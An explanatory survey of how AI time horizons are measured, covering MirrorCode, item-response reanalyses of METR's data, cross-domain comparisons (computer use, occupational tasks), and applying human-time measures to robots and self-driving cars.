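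Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes the job would take an engineer without AI help 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. That is roughly 7 to 57 times the 12-hour 50% horizon of the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6, on METR's suite.

One success does not establish a horizon, and Epoch estimated the human time rather than measuring it. The best versions of gotree also failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they did not strictly pass. The original code may have been in the model's training data. Epoch found that AI systems rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, but it may have helped.

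Larger programs are still harder for AI within MirrorCode. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, but every model failed on the most complex tasks. The time a task takes people can therefore be a good guide to its difficulty among tasks of one kind, but some kinds of hour-long task are much easier for AI than others. METR had hoped that MirrorCode would help with its shortage of long tasks. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about that shortage, concedes that the new tasks are less representative of those already in METR's suite.

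A commenter on the post about easy-to-verify tasks suggested redefining task length to account for them. A task's length would be the smallest number of hours, T, in which an unlimited supply of people could finish it if each worked for only T hours. For example, one person rebuilding a program can pick a failing test, see what the original does, fix the new version and hand it on. The commenter thought that AI horizons on such work might then be a few days or a week instead of months.

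The post's author agreed that this was reasonably likely, but wanted to cap total labour at about 100 times the usual amount, because otherwise a huge supply of people could succeed through sheer numbers. The author also pointed out that the new figures would be harder to translate into practical effects. A system with a one-week horizon under this definition might greatly speed up AI research, whereas a system with a one-week horizon under METR's definition would matter much less.

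### Inferring difficulty from AI results

To test whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, researchers need a measure of AI difficulty that does not use human time. The simplest is the average success rate of many AI systems on each task. When Kwa and colleagues plotted this rate against the logarithm of human completion time, a straight line accounted for 83% of the variation in success rate between tasks (R² = 0.83).

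*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 LessWrong post, objected that the line fits well only for SWAA, the tasks of up to about a minute. When a commenter recalculated the fit without SWAA, the share of variation in average success explained by task length (R²) fell to 51%. But the slope hardly changed, with average success dropping by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 on the full suite. Some of the fall in R² is expected, because a narrower range of lengths leaves less variation for length to explain.

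Average success rates are misleading when different systems attempt different tasks, since a task that only strong systems have tried will look easy. Item-response theory, which comes from educational testing, avoids this by inferring ability and difficulty together. A task is hard if even strong systems fail it, and a system is strong if it solves hard tasks. This sounds circular, but a computer can start from rough guesses and adjust both sets of numbers until they fit the recorded successes and failures as well as possible. In its simplest form, the theory uses this formula:

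log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

With a slope of 1, a system of ability 2 has a 73% chance of completing a task of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance of completing a task of difficulty 3. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change these chances, so the scale has no natural zero.

METR uses the same formula, with log2 of the horizon as the ability and log2 of the task length as the difficulty. This assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Researchers can check that assumption with item-response theory.

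### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, ran this check in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They started from the version of METR's curve that gives every system the same slope and built two alternatives.

Their first model replaces the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a smooth curve, which can bend but never goes down. The second also gives each task its own difficulty, which is the sum of three parts:

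- the difficulty expected from its human time
- a deviation that it shares with the other tasks in its family
- a deviation of its own

The second model also gives less weight to repeated attempts at a task, because they tend to have the same outcome.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time up to about 2 minutes, hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, and fairly steadily again beyond 30 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, succeeded at nearly the same rate throughout the 2-to-30-minute range. METR's curve can't level off in the middle, so it doesn't show this plateau.

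Tasks of the same length also differed in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian consider human time a good predictor if it explains at least as much of the variation in difficulty as all other causes combined. By this standard, they judge it a strong predictor across the whole suite but a weak one for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Knowing that a task takes people 25 minutes instead of 3 hardly helps to predict which systems will solve it.

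#### Tests on unseen tasks

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on task families left out of the fitting, about a fifth of the 79 at a time. METR also tested on left-out families in its own comparison of curves.

They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the predicted chance of success and the result. A prediction of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Two of the other scores measure how well the horizons near 50% and near 80% separate successes from failures. Combining the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. Both new models beat the common-slope curve in all 12, and that curve had beaten METR's standard curve in 11.

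The 12 comparisons use the same data, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which mainly date from the GPT-4 era. The new horizons for some of these systems fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For most systems, the data aren't enough to show that the new models predict better. For the strongest systems, all the curves are nearly identical, so the flat stretch makes little difference to the horizons of current systems.

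### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, an advance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first advance is much easier.

With a slope of 0.6, the log-odds of success normally drop by 2 when task length increases tenfold. If they dropped by only 0.2 between 3 and 30 minutes, a system with a three-minute horizon would already succeed on 45% of 30-minute tasks. Raising its success on three-minute tasks from 50% to 55% would be enough to give it a 30-minute horizon. Reaching a five-hour horizon would then require raising its success on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 88%.

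Replacing minutes with the ability scores of item-response theory does not fully solve this problem. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally* (2026), considers someone whose chance of beating another person on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Each rise is one unit of log-odds, but the two gains in mathematical ability are not necessarily equal. The scores can show that one system is stronger than another on these tasks, but they cannot show that one advance was twice as large as another without further argument.

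#### What remains of METR's trend

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their models don't use release dates, so fitting them cannot have introduced a trend over time. They also found that the ability scores from their second model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do.

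METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on its task suite, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. A system's ability score depends on its results on tasks of every length, so a range of less than four doublings in which longer tasks are no harder has little effect on the score.

This match depends on difficulty staying close to a straight line, which may not hold for new, longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rose between 40 and 400 hours, a small improvement could lengthen a system's horizon tenfold, and no one could foresee this from METR's standard curve. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside a plot of difficulty against human time, where such a flat stretch would be visible. They assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number can describe a system's ability, and that the human times are accurate and mean the same thing for every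 task.

### Predicting human time from AI results

If a task's difficulty for AI follows human completion time closely enough, researchers can estimate how long the task takes people from which AI systems solve it. BRIDGE, a method that Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed to do this. It gives each task a difficulty score and a discrimination score, which measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones.

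Liu and colleagues used METR's original 170 tasks to convert difficulty into minutes. A straight-line fit on difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much time. Across all their benchmarks, they had results for only about half of the possible system-task pairs. But when they removed half of those results and repeated the analysis, the new difficulty estimates correlated at 0.97 with the old ones.

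Liu and colleagues then tested the predictions on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking contest problems with records of how quickly people first solved each one. The prediction was between half and double the recorded time for 92.3% of the tasks. That is a small error, since METR puts only 80% of individual baseliners within a factor of three of a task's length. The predictions were less good at explaining the differences between tasks, with an R² of 0.45. They also left out tasks that no AI system had solved, so the test does not cover the hardest problems. The first person to solve a contest problem is faster than the typical successful professional whose times METR uses, so the close match may be partly luck.

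On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the predicted times increased across the annotators' four categories, which ranged from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also predicted times after reading the task descriptions, but their predictions separated the longer categories poorly. On Cybench, the two models ranked the tasks fairly well but consistently overestimated the times.

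BRIDGE gives a doubling time of about six months for the 50% horizon, close to METR's long-run figure. This validation is only partly independent of METR, though Liu and colleagues call it independent. They used METR's human times for the conversion and relied partly on METR's exponential trend to justify using a straight line. A straight line also can't show a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found.

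Agreement between measures may also come from how people build benchmarks. METR mostly creates tasks that AI systems can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, and says other developers do the same. Lewis argues that such choices could have made progress appear to speed up in 2024 both on METR's chart and on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and AI success. This goes against the premise that longer tasks are harder for AI, if price is a decent guide to the hours of work involved. METR would have expected it to be, and has no explanation for the result. Clients may also pay more for urgent work or rare skills, which would make price a poor substitute for time.

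### Why tasks of the same length differ

In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's task data looked for properties that make a task easier or harder for AI than expected from its length. GPT-5.4 explored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and graded each on about 25 features. These included whether a system could check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembled the system's training, and whether the system could improve its solution in small steps. The researcher then compared the grades with how far four recent systems' actual success rates differed from the rates their curves predicted from task length.

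The features explained very little. The three that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one in the wrong direction. Among a wider set, only one feature had a significant effect in the expected direction: whether known approaches were enough to solve the task. It barely passed the significance threshold on one of three measures.

This seems to conflict with the long horizons on easily checked work, but METR's tasks may be too similar to show the effect, since a program scores all of them. GPT-5.4 may also have graded some features wrongly, and errors in the human times would obscure any pattern. The researcher still suspects that similarity to training tasks and the chance to improve step by step matter most. So far, though, nobody can reliably predict by looking at one of METR's tasks whether it will be easier for AI systems than is typical for its length.

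#### Claude's results on longer tasks

On METR's original suite, some Claude models have done better on long tasks than on shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but roughly half of those lasting 4 to 16. Both Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better at 8 to 16 hours than at 2 to 4. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. OpenAI's models, except o4-mini, generally did worse as tasks got longer.

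*How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks that take people between two and four hours, most of them hacking exercises. It suggests, without direct evidence, that Anthropic avoided training its models on hacking for safety reasons. Half of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite are RE-Bench problems in machine learning, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing hacking with machine learning. The shorter group is also so small that two more successes would raise a success rate of 25% to 58%.

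A horizon alone would not reveal such a pattern. If the slope is fixed in advance and all tasks have equal weight, the horizon depends only on how many tasks a system solves. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks from 1 minute to 17 hours, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and a system solves 60 of them. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is about 70 minutes whether it solves the 60 shortest or the 60 longest. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced METR's exponential trend using only a fixed slope and each system's overall success rate.

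METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each system, so if a system solved only the longest tasks, its curve would rise with task length. The common-slope version would not show this reversal, but the raw success rates at each length, which METR displays for every system on its results page, would show it.

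## How horizons differ between software, reasoning and visual tasks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time-horizon method from software to other kinds of work. The best systems of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons on computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at about one to two minutes.

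Horizons for reasoning and programming were doubling every two to six months. Computer use was improving at a similar rate from a much lower level, which put it about two years behind. The horizon for driving doubled more slowly, about every 20 months. METR did not find growth clearly slower than exponential in any of these domains.

### Horizons from published scores

METR ran almost no new tests for this study. It chose existing benchmarks on which many leading systems had public scores, and for which it could at least estimate how long people take. These were the ones that did not involve driving or robots:

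| Benchmark | What the system does | Where METR got the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers difficult multiple-choice science questions | Times recorded by two experts for each question |
| MATH | Solves contest problems at five levels of difficulty | One METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Sits a practice version of a 15-question, three-hour US school contest | The same researcher's estimate of how test-takers should divide their time |
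| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming puzzles | His rough times from preparing for job interviews: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs bugs in real programs | Annotators' estimates |
| OSWorld | Operates desktop programs from screenshots | Length of demonstrations |
| WebArena | Carries out tasks on websites | Records of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Answers questions about videos | Length of the video |

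Most of these times are weaker evidence than METR's own timings. METR also treated human failure differently for OSWorld, MATH and Mock AIME, dividing the time a task takes by the share of people who succeed at it. Epoch AI gives about 112 seconds as the median time for an OSWorld task. People succeed on 72% of the tasks, so the adjusted length is about 155 seconds.

On Mock AIME, this adjustment matters far more than the solving time. Under METR's assumptions, the hardest question takes about 24 minutes, but only one in ten of the strong students it used as a reference would solve it. Dividing the time by that success rate gives an adjusted length of about four hours. METR makes no such adjustment on its own suite, and accepts that this may make its software horizons too short compared with the others.

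#### When only an overall score is public

Some benchmarks have published results for each task or difficulty level, so METR could estimate both a horizon and a slope for each system. Others have only an overall percentage, which many combinations of horizon and slope could produce. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the real one. On multiple-choice tests it also allowed for guessing, so 25% on four-option questions counts as no ability.

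Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes. The horizon that METR would infer from an overall score depends on the slope it assumes:

| Overall score | Slope 0.3 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 12.6 hours | 69 minutes | 25 minutes |

At a score of 60%, a wrong slope has little effect on the estimated horizon. At 90%, it can change the estimate by a factor of 30. All three estimates at 90% are longer than the longest task, so the benchmark has no 25-minute or 12-hour tasks that could show which is right. A system that solved every task would have only a lower limit on its horizon, because a benchmark can't establish a horizon much longer than its longest task.

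METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks for which it had detailed results. On its own suite, the shortcut produced horizons that were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, the true slope was much steeper than the assumed 0.6, so the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. To limit such errors, METR calculated doubling times only for the period when horizons were within the benchmark's range of task lengths.

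### Why video length failed as a measure

METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the systems had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. A system that solved 75% of one-minute tasks would solve 41% of one-hour tasks, compared with 8% at a slope of 0.6. A horizon gives little information about a system whose results hardly depend on task length.

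On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the benchmark has no videos longer than an hour.

One explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR checked this by running GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which has annotations marking the parts of each video that a viewer needs. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, but the confidence interval included zero.

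METR suspects that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video. Video length also differs from the time a person needs to answer, since a viewer can skip through the video to find the right scene. Real human times might have predicted success better, but METR could not find any. Video length's failure to predict success well is therefore evidence against using it as a substitute for human time, but it doesn't show whether human time itself would work for video.

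METR could not reliably measure the strongest systems' horizons on GPQA Diamond, because these systems did about as well on questions that took experts a long time as on quicker ones. Weaker systems did worse on the questions that took experts longer.

### Computer use, mathematics and video since 2025

When Epoch AI wrote about OSWorld in 2025, the best score was 42.5%, compared with about 72% for humans. Epoch expected systems to pass 85% by the end of that year. Progress was probably a little slower, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% in mid-2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

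Systems had little room left to improve on the original OSWorld, so the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators created a harder test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one task, the system has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, finding the amounts in receipts, and matching them to emails and bank records. It also has to react to a new email that arrives partway through, notice an inconsistency, and ask the user about it.

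Opus 4.8 had the best result, but it completed only 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 each. With partial credit, it scored 54.8%. Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, less than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones.

XLANG Lab did not calculate horizons, but METR's shortcut gives rough estimates. If the slope is 0.6 and every task takes the median time, Opus 4.8 has a horizon of about 12 minutes on OSWorld-Verified and 20 minutes on OSWorld 2.0. The 42.5% score from 2025 gives a horizon of about 80 seconds. By this estimate, computer-use horizons doubled three or four times in just over a year.

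Software horizons also grew quickly, from about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The ratio between the two domains was about 80 in 2025 and between 35 and 60 in 2026. The gap may have narrowed slightly, but the estimates are too crude to be sure. They come from different AI systems, and METR warns that its shortcut for estimating horizons can be badly wrong when a horizon is far from a benchmark's typical task length.

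For mathematics and video, METR's results page still refers readers to the 2025 study. In January 2026, METR repeated that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. School contest questions are too short to show whether this remains true now that software horizons exceed 12 hours, since even the hardest Mock AIME question has an adjusted length of only four hours. METR had suggested repeating the analysis on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems.

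### Text tasks from ordinary jobs

Few of these benchmarks resemble the work of a manager, a nurse or a lawyer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers far more occupations. The researchers, most of them at MIT FutureTech, started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time, which excluded mainly physical work.

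For each task, GPT-5 wrote one or more realistic examples of about 150 words, including all the information needed to do the work. Five of 41 language models then answered each example in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person.

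The study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Raters considered 60% of the answers usable without edits and judged 27% to be better than an average worker's. Success hardly depended on task length. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%.

That is a slope of only 0.08 per doubling, about a third of the threshold below which METR excludes a benchmark. The fitted curve gives the models as a group a 50% horizon of about 100 hours but an 80% horizon of under three seconds, a gap that shows why METR has such a threshold.

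Mertens and colleagues also calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than most of METR's estimates. They warn against relying on it, because when success barely falls as tasks get longer, a tiny rise in success lengthens the horizon a lot. They prefer to report success at a fixed task length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to over 70% on tasks that take people an hour and a half.

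#### Why the curve is so flat

When the researchers reanalysed METR's data in the same way, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times the drop in their own data. The drop was still 0.99 when they left out METR's shortest tasks. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

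The subject of the work doesn't explain the difference either. The slope varied between occupations, from 0.39 per tenfold increase in task time for personal care jobs to no measurable slope in about half of the groups, including law and health care. But for computer and mathematical jobs it was 0.29, close to the average for all jobs and far below the 1.08 in METR's software tasks.

The form of the tasks and the way people judged them probably explain the difference. Mertens and colleagues point out that METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, while theirs are open-ended. In METR's suite, one wrong step in a long program can make a test fail. A rater reading 700 words about a week-long project can accept a sensible answer without finding out whether it would work. The 700-word limit also excludes long tasks that require a long product. The researchers note that the limit could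 have hurt performance on long tasks and so made the curve steeper, but most answers were well below it.

### Why ten-minute jobs remained

In 2025, Epoch AI asked why AI had automated so little work if it could already do hour-long tasks. People still wrote emails, for example, most of which take less than an hour, and still did many ten-minute tasks.

One of Epoch's answers was that a horizon applies only to the domain in which someone measured it. Remote work makes up roughly 35% of the tasks in the US economy by some estimates, and software a much smaller share. Epoch cites a calculation by its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu for chess. Had researchers measured horizons on chess, computers would have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do almost no office work. (The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time.)

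Epoch also pointed to reliability, since horizons are much shorter at high success rates. The survey of ordinary jobs supports this. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve on which models produced usable answers to about 68% of ten-minute tasks, so someone would still have to read every answer to find the roughly one-third that needed more work.

The last answer was that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. Epoch's writer went through emails he had received and asked what an AI system would need in order to reply. Writing the replies would be easier than getting the necessary information. To answer a message about a possible job, the system would have to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To answer a follow-up to a conversation, it would have to know what he and the other person had said.

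Mertens and colleagues removed this obstacle by putting all the necessary information in the prompt, which they say may be difficult or expensive to do in a real workplace. Their 60% success rate therefore fits Epoch's explanation. A model that writes a good reply in a survey may still be no use for the same ten-minute job in an office, where finding out what to say takes most of the effort.

### Why computer use lags behind

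#### Poor tools

In 2025, clumsy tools seemed likely to be holding systems back on computer use, but METR doubted that clicking could explain the whole gap between computer use and other tasks. The OSWorld paper had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined, often after the system had planned the right steps. However, systems also had very short horizons on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying text instead of looking at a picture of it.

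Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it could take one action at a time and 18.2% when it could send several together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that the software around a model often limits performance more than the model does. The official OSWorld 2.0 tests mostly let systems act only through the screen, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes an agent that can also type commands into the operating system. Official scores may therefore understate what the same models could do.

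A better connection to the computer would probably not be enough, though. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and other methods that avoid the mouse, and it completed fewer tasks than Opus 4.7, which used the screen much more.

#### Missing abilities

XLANG Lab found that systems failed on OSWorld 2.0 because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. No system spent more than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes.

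Few of these weaknesses concern vision, so a system with perfect visual perception would still fail many of OSWorld 2.0's tasks. The same weaknesses would also cause problems in software work if instructions changed halfway through. Part of the gap between OSWorld 2.0 and METR's suite therefore reflects how the two sets of tasks are built.

#### What human time means

A task can be short because it is simple or because people are unusually good at it. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement drifts across a travel website. A person closes it without thinking. An AI system takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks there, but by then the button has moved. The task's length in minutes reflects people's hand-eye coordination, which the system lacks.

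Tasks that took people less than 30 minutes were often hard for AI systems on OSWorld 2.0. Only 11% were easy, while 44% were hard. Among tasks that took people more than two hours, 76% were hard. XLANG Lab concludes that METR's findings about software carry over only partly to computer use. The results by length are consistent with that conclusion, although the group of short tasks may be very small, since its percentages would fit as few as nine tasks. If even the shortest tasks have a success rate below 25%, something other than length makes them difficult.

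The mismatch can also favour AI, as it does in searches through very long texts. The relationship between human time and AI success can differ even between two kinds of programming. On LiveCodeBench, AI success falls steeply as the time people need increases. To match the slope on METR's suite, hard puzzles would have to take people 40 times as long as easy ones. METR thinks this is unlikely, and suspects that the hard puzzles are harder in ways other than taking longer.

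*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, questions whether one unit of time can express kinds of difficulty as different as digging a canal across Mexico, factoring an enormous number, discovering the laws of electromagnetism and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war. It accepts that horizons may help to track progress on particular kinds of difficulty.

A system whose horizon is 50 times shorter for computer use than for programming is not necessarily 50 times worse at it. Horizons scale with the time people take, so if people were ten times slower with a mouse and a screen, the computer-use horizon would be ten times longer and most of the gap would disappear.

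## Human time as a measure for physical and robotic tasks

People close a drifting advertisement quickly because of hand-eye coordination, a skill that the task's length in minutes hides. In physical work, such skills make up much of the job. This leads to an objection to measuring robots by human time, which has three premises:

- The time a person takes on a physical task depends largely on distance, weight, the speed of the human body and waiting.
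- The difficulty for a robot lies mainly in perception, contact with objects and recovery from slips.
- Distance, weight and waiting can increase without making perception or contact any harder, and the reverse.

If all three are true, a long physical task can be easy for a robot and a short one very hard.

An adult ties a shoelace in a few seconds but may need ten minutes to sweep a long corridor. The lace changes shape whenever the fingers touch it, and each loop hides part of the knot. Sweeping repeats one movement along a flat floor, and another stroke will collect any dust the broom misses. A person needs a few seconds to pull a key from a full pocket, telling it apart from coins by touch alone. Watching a kettle until it boils takes several minutes, but an electric kettle detects boiling with a metal strip that bends in the heat.

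These pairs show that a task can be quick for people but hard for robots, or slow for people but easy for robots. They don't show how often this happens. The first premise is also only partly true. Threading a needle takes people a long time because it is delicate, so human time sometimes does reflect difficult contact. A longer corridor also gives a sweeping robot more chances to get stuck, just as more forms give an AI system more chances to make a mistake.

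### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, while a one-year-old's perception and mobility were difficult or impossible to reproduce. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have had to see, move and handle things for a very long time, and large parts of the human brain now do this without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people do it slowly and with conscious effort.

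Human time doesn't measure how much processing a quick movement requires. Someone might take three seconds to find a key by touch and five minutes to multiply two six-digit numbers on paper. The multiplication takes 100 times as long, yet a pocket calculator does it instantly, while a robot needs a hand, a sense of touch and a great deal of computing to find the key.

Moravec's paradox compares physical skills with reasoning, so it suggests that robots will have much shorter time horizons than AI systems that write software. The paradox is consistent with long physical tasks being harder than short ones.

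Recent results also blur the division between reasoning and physical skill. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model, to a robot arm through software they call AMP1. The model succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across 12 tabletop tasks it had not been trained on. Two models built for robot control, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30.

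Opus made up for some of its missing dexterity by reasoning. When a bowl was too wide to grasp, for example, Opus pushed it until it hung over an edge that the gripper could reach. But its successful trials took 280 seconds on average, 211 of which it spent thinking.

### RLBench and Tesla's driver assistance

METR's 2025 study of different domains included two physical ones. One was RLBench, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does short tasks such as opening a drawer. METR used the length of the demonstrations supplied with 18 of these tasks as the human time, and took the robots' scores from a public leaderboard. A motion planner, which is a program that calculates a path for the arm, generated the demonstrations, so these "human times" do not come from timing people.

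METR included RLBench in its finding that no domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential, but it still wanted task-by-task results to test how strongly task length was related to difficulty there. When a benchmark reports only an overall score, METR uses the slope between task length and success rate from software tasks. An RLBench horizon calculated this way assumes that longer tasks are harder, which is the point in dispute.

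Driving is an ongoing activity rather than a problem to solve, which makes it different from opening a drawer. Each mile brings a new risk of a mistake, but the driving does not generally get harder as the journey gets longer. The natural measure is therefore how many miles or hours a car drives between interventions, when the person supervising it has to take over.

METR converted this measure into a time horizon for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under supervision:

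1. It took the average distance between interventions from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. It left out software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight.
2. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.
3. It multiplied the average time between interventions by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693.

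The last step assumes that the risk of an intervention is constant over time, as in Ord's half-life rule. If k is the average time between interventions, the chance of driving for time t without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% when t = k × ln 2. Suppose a car averages 100 miles between interventions, with half of those miles in cities. The 50 city miles take 100 minutes and the 50 highway miles take 50 minutes, so k is 150 minutes and the 50% horizon is 104 minutes.

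This conversion produced the 20-month doubling time for driving. That is roughly 1.5-fold growth each year, compared with eightfold at a four-month doubling time.

This trend covers only one company's product. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the necessary data. Tesla owners may also use the system only where they expect it to work well. If they started using it in harder conditions as it improved, the recorded interventions would understate its progress.

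The conversion adds little to the original measure. METR accepts the average time between failures as a valid metric for driving. The human time is distance divided by an assumed speed, so if traffic halved every car's speed and interventions per mile stayed the same, the horizon would double. The conversion also doesn't give human drivers a score on the scale, because no supervisor takes over from them. Crashes per mile would allow a more direct comparison with human drivers.

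### Household tasks lasting several minutes

Robot tests usually involve much shorter tasks than those in METR's software suite. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, demonstrations in the "long-horizon" category average 25 seconds.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition, comes closer to ordinary work. Teams control a simulated robot that does household chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, the account of the second-placed entry, compare the two years of the competition:

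| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Average human demonstration | 397 seconds | 352 seconds |
| Time limit, compared with the average person | 2 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Winner's success rate | 12.4% | 48.2% |

The median demonstration in 2026 lasted 5.58 minutes, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). This is close to the average of just under six minutes, so a few very long tasks are not inflating it.

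METR's shortcut gives a rough horizon for the winners. If every task had the average length and the slope were 0.6, as in software, the horizon would have grown in a year from about 40 seconds to just over five minutes. This is about three doublings, close to the pace in software. These estimates depend on a slope that nobody has established for household robots.

The human times also come from people operating the simulated robot through a control device, which is generally slower than using their own hands. How much slower depends on the device. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares four remote-control methods on real robots. Folding a towel took between 157 and 234 seconds, and scooping salt between 37 and 67. People were faster using their hands directly than using any of these methods. The robots' horizons on BEHAVIOR therefore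 depend partly on the organisers' choice of device.

### Duration, steps or neither

*Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) describes a training method that cut a three-armed robot's completion times by 31% to 50% across six tasks. The faster robot succeeded in 129 of 150 trials, compared with 126 for the slower version. Hanging up a towel took 84 seconds instead of 150, with 19 successes in 25 trials instead of 17. Because shortening the tasks barely changed the overall success rate, much of the original time had little to do with difficulty.

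Robots can also have very different success rates on tasks that are given the same amount of time. In one set of tests in *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, each attempt lasted about 1,150 control steps. The robot succeeded in 8% of attempts at a precise Lego task and 50% of attempts at arranging objects. This comparison uses the robot's running time, not human time, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

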